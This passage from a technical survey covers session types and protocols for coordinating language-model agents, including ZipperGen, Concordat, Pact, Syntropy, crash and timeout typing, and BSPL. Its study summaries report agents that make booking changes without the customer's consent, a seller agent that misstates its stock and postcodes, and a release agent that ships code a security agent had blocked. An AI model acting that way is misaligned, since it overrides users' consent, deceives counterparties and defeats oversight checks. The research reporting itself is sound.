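No published proposal appears to put session types in an Agent Card, but parts of the idea exist elsewhere. *iCPS-DL* (2024) presents a description language for industrial systems that gives each agent a local protocol in a notation close to local types. Its example agents include flow sensors and a program that makes estimates from their readings. Agora, another protocol for AI agents, lets them refer to a shared protocol document by its hash, which resembles a reference to a global type. However, the document is ordinary text, so nobody can project it mechanically.

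A firm can sign its Agent Card, and the signature would also cover a session type if the card included one. Partners could then confirm who published the type and hold the firm to it, but they would still need separate evidence that the agent conforms to it.

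## Holding language-model agents to a protocol

Sikaroudi (2026) points out in *Concordat* that session types assume every party is a program a type checker can examine, which a language model is not. The checker needs program text that sets out every send, receive and branch. A language model instead generates text from text, its output can change from run to run, and nobody can list in advance what it might send. A developer who wants a model-based agent to follow a local type therefore has to constrain the model while it runs or limit what it decides.

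Models left to coordinate by themselves give erratic results. *DPBench* (2026) tested them on the dining philosophers, a puzzle in which each person at a round table needs two forks to eat and shares each one with a neighbour. If everyone picks up one fork at once, they deadlock and nobody can eat. With five philosophers acting simultaneously, one model deadlocked in 90% of runs. The rate fell to zero after three rounds of discussion, or when the prompt included a paragraph on the order in which to claim the forks. A single round of messages made no significant difference. Doubling the group to ten cut the rate to 10%. A firm can't base a guarantee on a rate that changes this much with the prompt's wording or the group's size.

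### Code for the order, a model for the content

Most systems avoid the problem by letting ordinary code control the order of messages. The model only fills in content or picks one of the branches the code allows. The seller's program that passed the type check earlier works this way if a language model computes `inStock(item)` and `price(item)`. The model may be wrong about the stock, but it can't skip the offer and demand payment, because no line of the program does that.

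In *LLM-as-Code* (2026), each model call is a Python function. The function's written description becomes the prompt, and the system converts the model's reply into the function's return type. The surrounding Python code determines which function runs next. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between the model's reply and its use. A reply starts as a proposed value, becomes validated after format checks, and becomes committed only when it meets a stated policy, such as human approval.

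The Python library agentsparty combines this division of work with projection. In one of its examples, a writer sends drafts to a reviewer, who approves or rejects them, and a requester waits for the finished article. If the reviewer rejects a draft, the loop repeats and the requester receives no message. Projecting the protocol onto the requester would mean merging a receive with a jump back to the start of the loop, so the library raises an error before the first model call and does not run the protocol. The error message identifies the two branches that the requester can't tell apart and suggests notifying the requester after each rejection.

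However, the library runs all the roles inside one process, and its documentation lists deadlock freedom and liveness among the properties it does not guarantee.

### ZipperGen and choices with an owner

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, do prove deadlock freedom for their system, ZipperGen. Message sequence charts are a standard notation that draws each role as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between lines. A ZipperGen designer describes a set of such charts by writing a global workflow P:

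```
P ::=  ε                             nothing to do
    |  msg A(x) → B(y)               A sends x, and B stores it as y
    |  act A: y = f(x)               A computes something by itself
    |  P₁ ; P₂                       P₁, then P₂
    |  if c@B then P₁ else P₂        B decides which branch to take
    |  while c@B do P₁ exit P₂       B decides whether to repeat P₁
```

The function f can be a call to a model, a call to a tool, or a question to a human. ZipperGen relies only on the types of f's inputs and outputs. Every choice and every loop has an owner, the role whose variables determine whether the condition c holds.

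The escrow protocol without "cancel", which classical projection rejects, might look like this as a workflow:

```
msg B(item) → S(item)
act S: (available, price) = look_up(item)
if available@S then
    msg S(price) → B(price)
    act B: wanted = decide(price)
    if wanted@B then
        msg B(payment) → E(payment)
        msg E(true) → S(paid)
    else ε
else ε
```

Language models could carry out both `look_up` and `decide`. To project the workflow, ZipperGen goes through the choices and finds every role that takes part in either branch. The owner then sends each of these roles a control message with its decision. The escrow agent's program becomes:

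```
take S's decision on "available"
    true:    take B's decision on "wanted"
                 true:    receive payment from B;  send true to S
                 false:   stop
    false:   stop
```

Each role that acts in a branch now knows which branch it is in, so projection has no branches to merge, and every workflow has a projection. This requires extra messages. A completed sale takes eight, four of them control messages, whereas the original protocol with "cancel" takes five. ZipperGen informs every role in the branches of the choice, but the relative types of van den Heuvel and colleagues forward it only to roles whose later behaviour depends on it.

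Some workflows need these messages. Bollig and colleagues describe a role A that repeats a loop for as long as its coin tosses come up heads, while a role B has to perform one step in each round. A's tosses are private, so B can't determine how many steps to take unless A sends it a message.

Control messages also help a role read its messages in the right order. In another example, a planner may send a plan to a human reviewer and then, without waiting, to an executor. The reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator, and the executor sends it a result. The workflow requires the orchestrator to handle the critique first, but the result may arrive earlier. The orchestrator learns from the planner's control message that a review is under way, so it waits for the critique. A designer can use the same kind of ordering to ensure that a risky tool call comes after a human's approval.

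### What the Lean proof covers

Bollig and colleagues prove that, once the control messages are removed, the generated programs can complete exactly the runs that the workflow describes. They also prove that every partial run can be extended to a complete one, which is their definition of deadlock freedom. The difficult case is a sequential workflow P₁ ; P₂, because fast roles may start P₂ while slow ones are still executing P₁. Their central lemma shows that the slow roles can always finish P₁ consistently with what the fast ones have already done.

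They checked all the definitions and results in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. Unlike Keskin and colleagues' Rocq proof of liveness, the Lean proof covers queues of any length and needs no merge, but its conclusion is weaker in several ways.

The theorems are about runs that end. They treat each condition as if it could be true or false, so in the proof a loop can always exit. A loop whose real condition never becomes false still counts as deadlock-free, although the roles waiting for it to end will wait forever. The theorems don't cover fairness either, so they don't rule out a scheduler that never runs one of the roles.

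The proof also assumes that every action returns. Bollig and colleagues leave to future work both model calls that never return and the timeouts that would handle them. If the seller's model hangs during `look_up`, the buyer and the escrow agent both wait for a decision that doesn't come. In the paper's main example, two models assess a patient's notes separately and then exchange verdicts until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. A single call could still block the session, because the maximum limits only the number of rounds.

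The software also now has features that the paper's grammar lacks. ZipperGen's *Global workflows for LLM agents* shows two loops that run in parallel and share agents, but the workflow language in the paper has no parallel construct.

### Workflows that a model writes

Since every well-typed workflow has a projection, a language model can write a workflow while the system is running, without having to match up sends and receives across several programs. ZipperGen then checks the workflow's syntax and types, projects it and runs it.

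Bollig and colleagues tried this with a small arithmetic task. Each model had to write a workflow that spread the calculation (2−4)·(2+3) + 3/(3−x) over three calculator agents, with x equal to 2 or 3. When x is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole expression as 0. Each model had ten runs of up to eight attempts, and saw the error message after each rejected attempt.

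| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six returned the wrong answer, −10, because they set only the division to zero. GPT-4.1 never had a workflow rejected, yet it got fewer answers right than GPT-4.1 mini, which needed about four attempts per run. These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better at both getting workflows accepted and getting answers right. But the projection theorem concerns only the messages, so it applies equally to workflows that return wrong answers and those that return right ones.

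### A firm that brings its own agent

To use ZipperGen, firms that don't know each other must all accept one global workflow. They can keep their prompts and models private, because the workflow gives only the name, inputs and outputs of each action, and a firm can hide several internal steps inside one action. They also have to agree on who runs the code. The ZipperGen package starts every role as a thread and connects the threads with queues, so one party would host all the agents. The theory would let each firm run its generated program on its own machine if the network delivered every message in order.

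The guarantee covers only generated programs. Suppose the buyer's firm insists on its own agent, which ignores control messages and sends none:

1. B asks for an item. S has it, sends its decision to B and E, and then sends B the price.
2. B ignores the decision, takes the price, sends the payment to E and finishes.
3. E has taken S's decision and waits for B's. The message at the head of the queue from B is the payment, which E can't accept yet.
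4. S waits for B's decision too.

The buyer has paid, but the sale never goes through. Control messages carry a reserved tag, so E's program could recognise the mismatch and raise an error. S has received nothing, so it has no mismatch to detect. The buyer's firm could rewrite its agent to send the right control messages, but the paper has no counterpart to subtyping that would let the other firms check the replacement.

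### Concordat and the tools a model can see

Sikaroudi's Concordat, another Python library, restricts a single agent. The developer writes the agent as a class whose methods are tools, and marks each tool with the state in which the agent may use it and the states it can lead to. An agent that issues refunds might have this protocol:

```
start                verify the customer's identity    →  verified, or denied
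verified             propose a refund                  →  awaiting approval
awaiting approval    ask a human to approve it         →  refunded, or denied
```

On each turn, the library shows the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. If the model calls another tool, it gets an error message and the tool does not run. When the developer defines the class, the library also checks that every state is reachable and can lead to a final state. The adapter in *Strabo* (2026) offers an agent a similar list of permitted actions, but its protocols constrain the information in messages instead of their order.

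Withholding a tool can prevent the deadlock that follows when a monitor drops the seller's "counter" message. If each message were a Concordat tool, the seller's model would be given only "offer" and "none". If it called "counter" anyway, it would get an error and could choose again.

The model could also choose nothing. A Concordat run can end because the model refuses, stops to ask a question or uses up its token budget. A route to a final state always exists, but the library can't make the model take it.

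Developers can extend one another's agents by writing subclasses. Concordat rejects a subclass that reaches one of the parent's states by a forbidden route, for example by adding a tool that issues a refund without approval. This check is weaker than session subtyping, because it lets a subclass leave out choices that the parent offers.

### Customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another plays the service agent. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its prompt and can use every tool at any time. The Concordat agent can use the tools that change bookings only if the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

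With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule, and each passed 44 of the 50 tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to object the first time the agent asked for confirmation, for instance by telling it to stop asking and proceed, but to say yes if it asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
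| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

Neither difference in the pass rate is statistically significant. With Haiku, the standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of them, the Concordat agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human, while the standard agent made the change without permission. Sikaroudi then added instructions for the Concordat agent to keep asking politely. In the next test, which used GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11, but because the model had also changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the instructions alone.

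The zeros in the table are weak evidence, as Sikaroudi acknowledges. The same search for "yes" unlocks the tools and counts the violations, so the Concordat agent could only score zero. The search would also count "yes, but not that one" as consent. The standard agent's violations are more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the unconfirmed changes and found only two that could reasonably count as permission. The benchmark missed most of these violations. In the first Haiku test under pressure, it gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the standard agent broke the rule, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

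Sikaroudi lists projection from a global type as future work. For now, each developer writes and runs a protocol for one agent, without needing anyone's agreement. If a partner refuses to use Concordat, the restrictions still apply to the developer's own agent, but they don't guarantee anything about the session as a whole. The buyer that waits for a receipt and the seller that waits for the payment could both pass Concordat's checks and still deadlock. Firms could avoid this by deriving each agent's states and tools from a projected local type. Each firm would then have to trust the others not to give their agents any other way to send messages.

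### Pact and the reasons to follow a protocol

ZipperGen and Concordat do not explain why a firm would want its agent to follow the protocol. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) takes up this question with a language for choreographies. A choreography is a single program for all the participants, from which a compiler derives each one's part, much as projection does. In the usual example, a seller computes a price and a buyer accepts any price within its budget. Gopinathan and colleagues object that a real seller may charge more if it expects the buyer to pay, and a real buyer may turn down a price it can afford.

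Pact therefore marks the points where a participant makes a free choice, and adds what each participant cares about and which facts neither controls. A purchase might look like this:

```
the world chooses     the quality of the item
the buyer values      the quality of the item
                      B → S: ask
the seller chooses    a price
                      S → B: offer(price)
the buyer chooses     accept or reject
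```

Every such protocol defines a game in the mathematical sense. Gopinathan and colleagues wrote a solver that works out how each side should play by simulating how the other side reasons. At the simplest level, the buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality and accepts expensive offers more often. A seller that foresees this charges a high price whatever the quality. As the solver adds levels of reasoning, the buyer still takes a high price as a sign of quality, but with less and less confidence. The economist George Akerlof described a similar effect in 1970 in markets where buyers can't judge what they are buying.

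Pact suits firms that have not yet agreed on a protocol. Any agent can propose one, and the others can analyse it using their private beliefs before accepting it or making a counter-proposal. Agents have to declare what they value, but they don't have to declare how much they value it.

The analysis covers only the choices that the protocol lists. In the original choreography, the seller sends the book before the buyer pays, so a buyer that kept the book and didn't pay would leave the seller waiting. Pact's version doesn't include the choice to withhold payment, because the exchange is one step that follows automatically once the buyer accepts. The designer would have to add "pay or don't pay" as a choice before the solver could show how tempting it is to keep the money.

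Pact also does not check that a firm runs the part it agreed to. Gopinathan and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they have not yet given the language a formal semantics or proved that its translation into games is correct.

### Syntropy and protocols that a model revises

A language model can also help revise a protocol. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, in which a model receives a local type and writes subtypes of it. Each subtype can safely replace the original when messages wait in queues.

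Their example is the server in a federated learning system. It receives an update from client P, then one from client Q, and then sends either a standard or a weighted result. One subtype reads Q's update before P's, which is harmless because the two arrive in separate channels. Another subtype always sends the standard result. A server that ignored Q's update would not be a subtype, and the session could deadlock.

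Because asynchronous subtyping is undecidable, Syntropy uses two approximate checks. While the model is writing a type, a quick check discards any partial type that it can show has no valid completion. A slower check then examines each finished type. This second check never accepts an invalid subtype, though it rejects some valid ones.

Li, Hou and Yoshida trained an open coding model with 7 billion parameters on 10,800 examples and tested it on 100 local types. Without the checks, 60.4% of its grammatically correct outputs were valid subtypes, compared with 9.7% before training. With the checks, the trained model reached 99.2% but used about three times as many tokens. Four other models were trained in the same way, and validity with the checks ranged from 95.6% to 99.5% across all five.

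As with Concordat, the filter and the measurement are closely related, because both use the same published subtyping algorithm. This matters less here because the algorithm accepts only types that are safe by a mathematical definition, whereas a customer's "yes" is only a rough sign of consent. Validity is still weak evidence of usefulness, since an exact copy of the original type counts as a valid subtype.

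Larger general-purpose models, given the same prompts but no special training, covered few of the test types. GPT-5.5 produced subtypes for 18% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4%, mostly the simpler types, while the trained models produced subtypes for every type. Most of the general-purpose models' grammatically correct outputs were valid, at 99.3% for GPT-5.5 and 95.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Of the four systems, Syntropy requires the least from other firms. A firm can run it privately on its own local type, whether or not its partners use it. The partners do have to conform to their own local types, and the network has to provide queues. Li, Hou and Yoshida generate only types, so the firm still has to build an agent that follows the new type. If a language model decides which messages that agent sends, a type checker can't confirm that the agent follows the type.

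## Failures that a correct protocol does not exclude

A firm can lose a sale even if its agent follows its local type. Another agent may crash, answer too late, or wait for something in a different session. Agents may also compete for a resource that does not appear in any message, or send false information. Researchers have extended session types to cover some of these failures, but each extension requires more messages, more assumptions or more knowledge about the agents.

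### Crashes

Suppose the buyer accepts an offer and crashes before paying. The escrow agent keeps waiting for "pay" or "cancel", and the seller keeps waiting for "paid". *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (Barwell, Hou and colleagues, 2023) covers such failures, in which an agent stops at an arbitrary moment and never recovers. Wherever a role receives from a role that might crash, the designer adds a branch labelled "crash". No agent sends this label. The receiver takes the branch when it tries to receive and detects that the sender has crashed.

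In their example, a client C reads the records of a logger L through an interface I:

```
L → I: trigger.
C → I: { read.   I → L: read.   L → I: report.   I → C: report.   end,
         crash.  I → L: fatal.  end }
```

If the client crashes before it sends "read", the interface tells the logger to stop. The messages between the logger and the interface need no crash branches because the designer has declared both roles reliable, meaning they never crash. A designer may declare every role reliable or none, and declaring every role reliable gives ordinary session types. Barwell and colleagues prove that programs that pass the type check keep communication safety, deadlock freedom and liveness under any set of reliability assumptions.

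Adding crash branches can make a working protocol fail projection. Take the escrow protocol, declare the seller S and the escrow agent E reliable, and consider only crashes that happen after the buyer B has finished talking to the seller:

```
after accept:           B → E: { pay.     E → S: paid.  end,
                                 crash.   E → S: void.  end }
after reject or none:   B → E: { cancel.  end,
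                                 crash.   end }
```

After a crash, E should inform S if S is waiting for money, and otherwise send nothing. But E never saw the messages between B and S, so it can't tell which to do. Full merge fails because "S ⊕ void. end" and "end" both follow the label "crash". As with plain merge, the repair is to make E report to S at the end of every session, which adds a message to every failed sale even if no buyer ever crashes.

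The choice of reliable roles matters just as much. If E might crash too, S needs a crash branch for the message "paid", and in that branch S can't determine whether the buyer, B, has paid. Only receivers detect crashes in this theory, and B never receives anything from E, so if E has crashed, B still sends "pay" and finishes normally. If the firms declare E reliable and it crashes anyway, S has no branch to take and waits forever. A firm can test its own servers before it declares them reliable, but it has to rely on an unfamiliar firm's claims about that firm's servers.

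Barwell and colleagues also describe a system by Peters and others in which a receiver continues with a default value when a message fails to arrive. A seller whose default is "not paid" would then keep the goods even if the buyer had paid. They describe another approach, by Le Brun and Dardha, that also covers lost, delayed or reordered messages, but the properties that a checker must establish become undecidable.

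### Time limits

On a real network, an agent usually concludes that another has crashed when the other has been silent for too long. With timed session types, a protocol can include these time limits. *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* (Hou and Lagaillardie, 2024) gives each role a clock and each send and receive a time window. In the paper's example, a satellite must send data to a server between 6 and 7 on its own clock, and the server must receive the data in the same window on its own clock.

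Two programs can respect these windows and still fail to communicate. For example, the satellite's program may send between 6.5 and 6.9, while the server's program listens only from 6 to 6.3. An earlier timed system by Bocchi and others prevents this with strict conditions on the protocol. Every partial run must still be able to finish in time, and a receiver must never have to wait for a punctual sender. Hou and Lagaillardie consider these conditions impractical and let the timeout happen. The program that runs out of time notifies all the others, and the session ends for everyone. Their Rust tools add negligible overhead compared with an untimed version.

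Deadlock freedom means less in practice under this approach, because a program can now end by aborting. When the buyer is waiting for the receipt and the seller for the payment, a 30-second limit lets both give up and look for other partners. But the same limit ends a correct sale if the seller's language model needs 40 seconds to find a price. A longer limit aborts fewer correct sales but wastes more time on deadlocked ones. In the theory, all clocks also advance at the same rate, which separate firms can only approximate.

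Timeouts cause a related problem in tests with language models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own private documents and could reach the others only by message. When a wait timed out, the agent received a notice and carried on.

In one legal task, a lead agent asked several specialists for help, waited four times, and then filed its memorandum. One specialist held the expert report that the task needed, but it was waiting for a colleague. By the time it gave up waiting and sent its assessment, the lead had stopped accepting messages. The assessment never arrived, even though no agent was stuck. The memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1.

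The lead filed too early in a larger share of runs when there were more agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that current agent communication software can't tell a deadlock from a request that somebody is still working on.

### Several sessions at once

The duality check finds the deadlock over the receipt and the payment when both messages belong to one protocol. Now suppose the firms use a standard protocol for payments and another for receipts:

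```
payment protocol:   B → S: payment. end
receipt protocol:   S → B: receipt. end

buyer:    receive the receipt in one session,  then send the payment in the other
seller:   receive the payment in one session,  then send the receipt in the other
```

Two programs can deadlock across two sessions even when each session's protocol is a single message and can't deadlock on its own. If each program waits to receive in one session before it sends in the other, both wait forever, although both follow their local types in both sessions. Coppo, Dezani-Ciancaglini and colleagues give two such programs in *Global Progress for Dynamically Interleaved Multiparty Sessions* and point out that both pass the original type check from 2008. If either program sends before it receives, both sessions finish.

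Coppo and colleagues add a check, which they call an interaction type system. It records where each program waits in one session before it acts in another. The buyer waits for the receipt before it pays, and the seller waits for the payment before it sends the receipt. These dependencies form a cycle, so the programs fail the check.

In a separate paper, Coppo, Dezani-Ciancaglini and colleagues explain that the check has three rules for a program that joins a session, and that one must choose the right rule for each service. On a network without queues, senders can get stuck as well as receivers, so *Taming Concurrency for Verification Using Multiparty Session Types* (2019) records dependencies for both.

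Another method assigns priorities to actions and requires every program to perform its actions in priority order. The buyer passes only if receipts come before payments, and the seller passes only if payments come first. No assignment lets both pass, so the method correctly rejects the pair, since the two programs can't work together.

*From Lock Freedom to Progress Using Session Types* (2013) uses this method and names its main weakness, which is that wherever a program waits, the checker has to know every channel the program will use afterwards. A partner that sees only the seller's type for the payment protocol learns that the seller receives a payment, but not that the seller's code sends no receipt before then. The seller could publish that rule, but a cycle can also run through sessions the buyer doesn't know about. For example, the seller may be waiting for its bank, and the bank for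 the buyer. To exclude every cycle, all the firms would have to disclose how their agents order actions across all their sessions.

Some logic-based systems prevent cycles by restricting how programs connect. *Speak Now* (Fowler and Hu, 2026) describes these systems as creating a session and its participating programs in a single step. This doesn't suit agents that were already running before they connected.

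Fowler and Hu take a different approach in their programming language, Maty. A Maty program never stops to wait for a particular message. It stores a handler, which is code for dealing with that message, and returns to a loop that runs whichever handler has a message ready. In one of their examples, a server gives out fresh identification numbers to any number of clients, each at a different point in its own session. They prove that every unfinished session can eventually continue, provided that all the handlers finish. A handler that calls a language model must therefore stop waiting if no answer arrives.

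Maty prevents the deadlock between buyer and seller partly by disallowing the rules they follow. In the core language, a program has to send every message that is due before it returns to the loop, so once the payment session has started, the buyer has to pay whether or not it has a receipt.

If the buyer joins a payment session only after a receipt arrives, and the seller joins a receipt session only after a payment arrives, neither session ever starts. The sale doesn't happen, even though neither agent breaks a protocol. Maty's progress theorem allows this outcome because it permits a system to stop when no session is open and none can begin.

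The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested could wait for a message from anyone, which resembles Maty's loop, or from one named agent. The second option makes circular waits possible.

### Resources that no message mentions

Agents can also block one another without waiting for a message. In *DPBench*, which adapts the dining philosophers puzzle, each philosopher is a copy of the same language model. It sees only its two forks, its hunger and the number of meals it has had. At each step, it can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. All the philosophers act at once, and if two grab the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher that holds both forks eats and then puts them down. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

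In some runs, the philosophers discuss their plans before each step. In every round of discussion, each one sends a message to all the others. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave these results:

| Rounds of discussion before each step | Runs | Deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% |
| One | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three | 20 | 0.0% |
| Five | 20 | 5.0% |

With a single round of messages, the philosophers all announce a plan at the same time and then act. With three rounds, they can change their plans after reading each other's messages. In the three-round setting, their actions matched their stated plans 76.2% of the time.

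Without discussion, the other models' deadlock rates ranged from 25.0% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 76.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. Philosophers that chose their actions at random deadlocked in 13.3% of runs, a rate that can't be distinguished from GPT-5.2's with so few runs. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact rates matter less than how strongly the rates depend on the number of rounds.

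The benchmark also defines "deadlock" loosely. It counts any step after which all the forks are taken and nobody holds two, although a philosopher could still put its fork down. It also counts runs that reach the 30-step limit before everyone has had enough meals. The rates therefore measure failures to coordinate, some of which the philosophers might have resolved with more time.

A protocol check doesn't detect this problem. Without discussion, the agents send no messages, so there is nothing to check. With one round of discussion, every agent sends a message and reads the others, and the discussion ends as it should. Yet 86.7% of these runs deadlocked, because the agents take and release forks outside the protocol.

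A designer can bring a resource into the protocol by giving it a role. Suppose two firms' agents, X and Y, both need a warehouse slot W and a delivery van V. Each resource serves one agent at a time and replies "locked" when that agent may use it:

```
X:   W ⊕ lock.  W & locked.  V ⊕ lock.  V & locked.  W ⊕ free.  V ⊕ free.  end
Y:   V ⊕ lock.  V & locked.  W ⊕ lock.  W & locked.  V ⊕ free.  W ⊕ free.  end
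```

A joint check finds the following run:

```
1.  X locks the slot, and Y locks the van.
2.  X asks for the van, and Y asks for the slot.
3.  X waits for the van, which waits for Y to free it.
    Y waits for the slot, which waits for X to free it.
```

If both agents have to ask for the slot first, the deadlock disappears. The prompt that ended the deadlocks in *DPBench* similarly required even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left fork first.

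Giving resources their own roles makes the protocol harder to analyse. The slot has to serve whichever agent writes first, but ordinary global types require each choice to have a single sender. The firms would have to check the local types together and use a system that lets a role wait for messages from several senders at once.

The firms could also make the resource refuse requests instead of letting agents wait. Fowler and Hu's server does this, answering "unavailable" while another client holds its lock. In general, though, two agents that each hold one lock could keep requesting each other's lock forever, so the firms would also have to check that every agent eventually gets its turn.

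Someone also has to notice that the agents share a resource. Two sellers may not know that they depend on the same warehouse or that their agents draw on the same quota of model calls.

### Wrong values and false statements

Suppose the seller offers an item for 100, meaning dollars, and the buyer takes the price to be in euros. The message has the right label and carries an integer, so every check of labels and data types passes. Refinement types catch more mistakes by attaching conditions to values:

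```
offer(price: int,  currency: text)     where  price > 0  and  currency is EUR or USD
pay(amount: int,   unit: text)         where  amount = price  and  unit = currency
```

A checker with access to the code can try to prove that a program only sends values that meet these conditions. No checker can decide this for every program and every condition, so practical tools limit the kinds of condition a designer can write. If a language model chooses the price, the code contains no calculation for the checker to analyze. The program then has to test the value before sending it, or a monitor has to test the message in transit, like the one that dropped a negative bank balance. If the value fails the test, the receiver may wait forever unless the protocol has a branch for a rejected value.

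The escrow agent can check the payment only if somebody tells it the price. If only the buyer does, a dishonest buyer can understate both the price and the payment. If the seller also sends the price, the escrow agent can compare the two prices, but the protocol needs another message and the seller has to disclose its price to a third party.

These conditions can compare values in messages with one another and with fixed limits, but not with facts outside the messages. If the seller lists the price in dollars in its catalogue but its agent writes "100 EUR", the buyer pays 100 euros and every condition still holds.

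A correct protocol also doesn't guarantee that the agents are honest. The escrow agent's local type allows "paid" only after "pay", so a monitor can catch an escrow agent that sends "paid" too early, but it can't detect whether the "pay" message moved any money. The firms could add the bank as a role and require its signed confirmation, which helps if they trust the bank more than the escrow agent.

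A test by Shekkizhar and colleagues gives an example of a false "none". A buyer's agent wanted eight tents by a certain date. The seller's agent replied that only two display units were left and that the rest would have to wait for a factory delivery, although the warehouse had 40. The buyer's agent noticed that this contradicted the seller's public shipping board and asked about it twice, but then accepted the seller's explanation and gave up the purchase. In the escrow protocol, this would be an ordinary run in which S answers "none".

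In another test, an escrow platform had to decide whether to refund a buyer whose parcel had gone astray. The two sides gave different tracking numbers, so the platform refused to pay the seller. But it could refund the buyer only if the seller's delivery postcode differed from the one in the order. The seller's agent said that the postcodes matched, although its own record showed 10001 and the order showed 94110. The platform accepted this answer and kept the $428 on hold.

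A condition on values would have helped here if the protocol had required the seller to send the postcode itself instead of a statement that it matched, because the platform could then have compared the two postcodes. A seller willing to lie could still have sent 94110, and only the carrier's record would have shown the truth.

### How many observed failures a protocol could prevent

Shekkizhar and colleagues study failures in teams of agents without assuming, as earlier studies mostly did, that all the agents work for one organisation. They ran 488 scenarios, from legal work to auctions, with models such as Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They sort the failures into 20 kinds and suggest where in the software each could best be fixed. For six of the 20, the protocol is one of the places they suggest.

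By "protocol" they also mean things like fields that record where a piece of information came from, which are not part of a session type. It is therefore more useful to ask what rules on the order and content of messages could do about particular failures:

| Failure | What a protocol could do |
|---|---|
| An agent never contacts a peer that holds material it needs | Require the request, if the designer knows who holds the material |
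| Agents question one another in a loop and never submit their work | Limit the number of rounds |
| The lead agent files before a peer has replied | Require the reply before the filing |
| A release agent ships code that a security agent has blocked | Omit "ship" from the branch after "block" |
| A delegated task loses a limit, such as a maximum price | Send the limit as a value and check it at every step |
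| Two parties file records that disagree | Compare the values before accepting the records |
| An agent reveals private information in its messages | Restrict the permitted fields, though not the content of free text |
| An agent believes a false statement | Nothing, unless a role with independent evidence takes part |
| Buyers collude against a market's rules | Nothing, if each buyer's messages are valid |

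The blocked release is the clearest example of a failure that session types could help prevent. The security agent detected a malicious package and sent "block", but nothing forced the release agent to comply, and it shipped the code anyway. A monitor that enforced the release agent's local type could have stopped the release, provided that the agent could not ship the code without going through the monitor.

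By a generous count, rules on message order could help with five of the 20 kinds of failure, and rules on values or times with another four. Together these are just under half of the kinds, but Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report how often each kind occurs, so the share of all failures is unknown. One of the most widespread kinds is one that rules on messages can't prevent by themselves. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Checks of this sort happened only where the scenario imposed them, as when an automatic comparison rejected a result whose numbers were too far off.

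The runs also can't show how many deadlocks session types would prevent. To avoid deadlocks, the test software queued messages that crossed and ended waits that lasted too long. Some agents that would otherwise have stayed stuck may instead be counted in the results as filing too early.

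## Information-based protocols and model checking

Researchers on multiagent systems have an alternative to session types that defines a protocol by the information in its messages instead of their order. Their main language is BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which Munindar Singh introduced in 2011. For each message, the designer lists what the sender must already know and what new information the message creates. Agents may then send messages in any order that meets these conditions.

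### The escrow protocol in BSPL

The purchase between buyer B, seller S and escrow agent E might look like this:

```
Escrow {
  roles       B, S, E
  parameters  out ID key, out item, out closed

  B → S: ask      [out ID key, out item]
  S → B: offer    [in ID key, in item, out reply, out price]
  S → B: none     [in ID key, in item, out reply, out failed]
  B → S: accept   [in ID key, in price, out decision, out agreed]
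  B → S: reject   [in ID key, in price, out decision, out failed]
  B → E: pay      [in ID key, in price, in agreed, out payment]
  E → S: paid     [in ID key, in price, in payment, out closed]
  B → E: cancel   [in ID key, in failed, out closed]
}
```

The word "in" marks a value the sender must already know, "out" marks a value the sender doesn't know yet and sets by sending the message, and "nil" marks a value the sender must not know and does not set. `ID` is the key, so each value of `ID` identifies one session, in which every other parameter can have only one value. A session is complete when all the parameters in the third line have values.

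An agent can work out what it may send from its own history. For the buyer, the rules give:

| Messages so far | What the buyer knows | What it may send |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | ask |
| ask | ID, item | Nothing |
| ask, offer | ID, item, reply, price | accept or reject |
| ask, offer, accept | The same, with decision and agreed | pay |
| ask, offer, reject | The same as after the offer, with decision and failed | cancel |
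| ask, none | ID, item, reply, failed | cancel |

The buyer can also start another session at any time by sending "ask" with a new `ID`. It can't send both "accept" and "reject" in one session, because both set `decision`. It can't pay before accepting, because only "accept" sets `agreed`.

BSPL needs no merge, since a role's part is the list of messages it sends or receives. BSPL still exposes the flaw in the protocol without "cancel", because no message would set `closed` after "none", so the session could never be complete.

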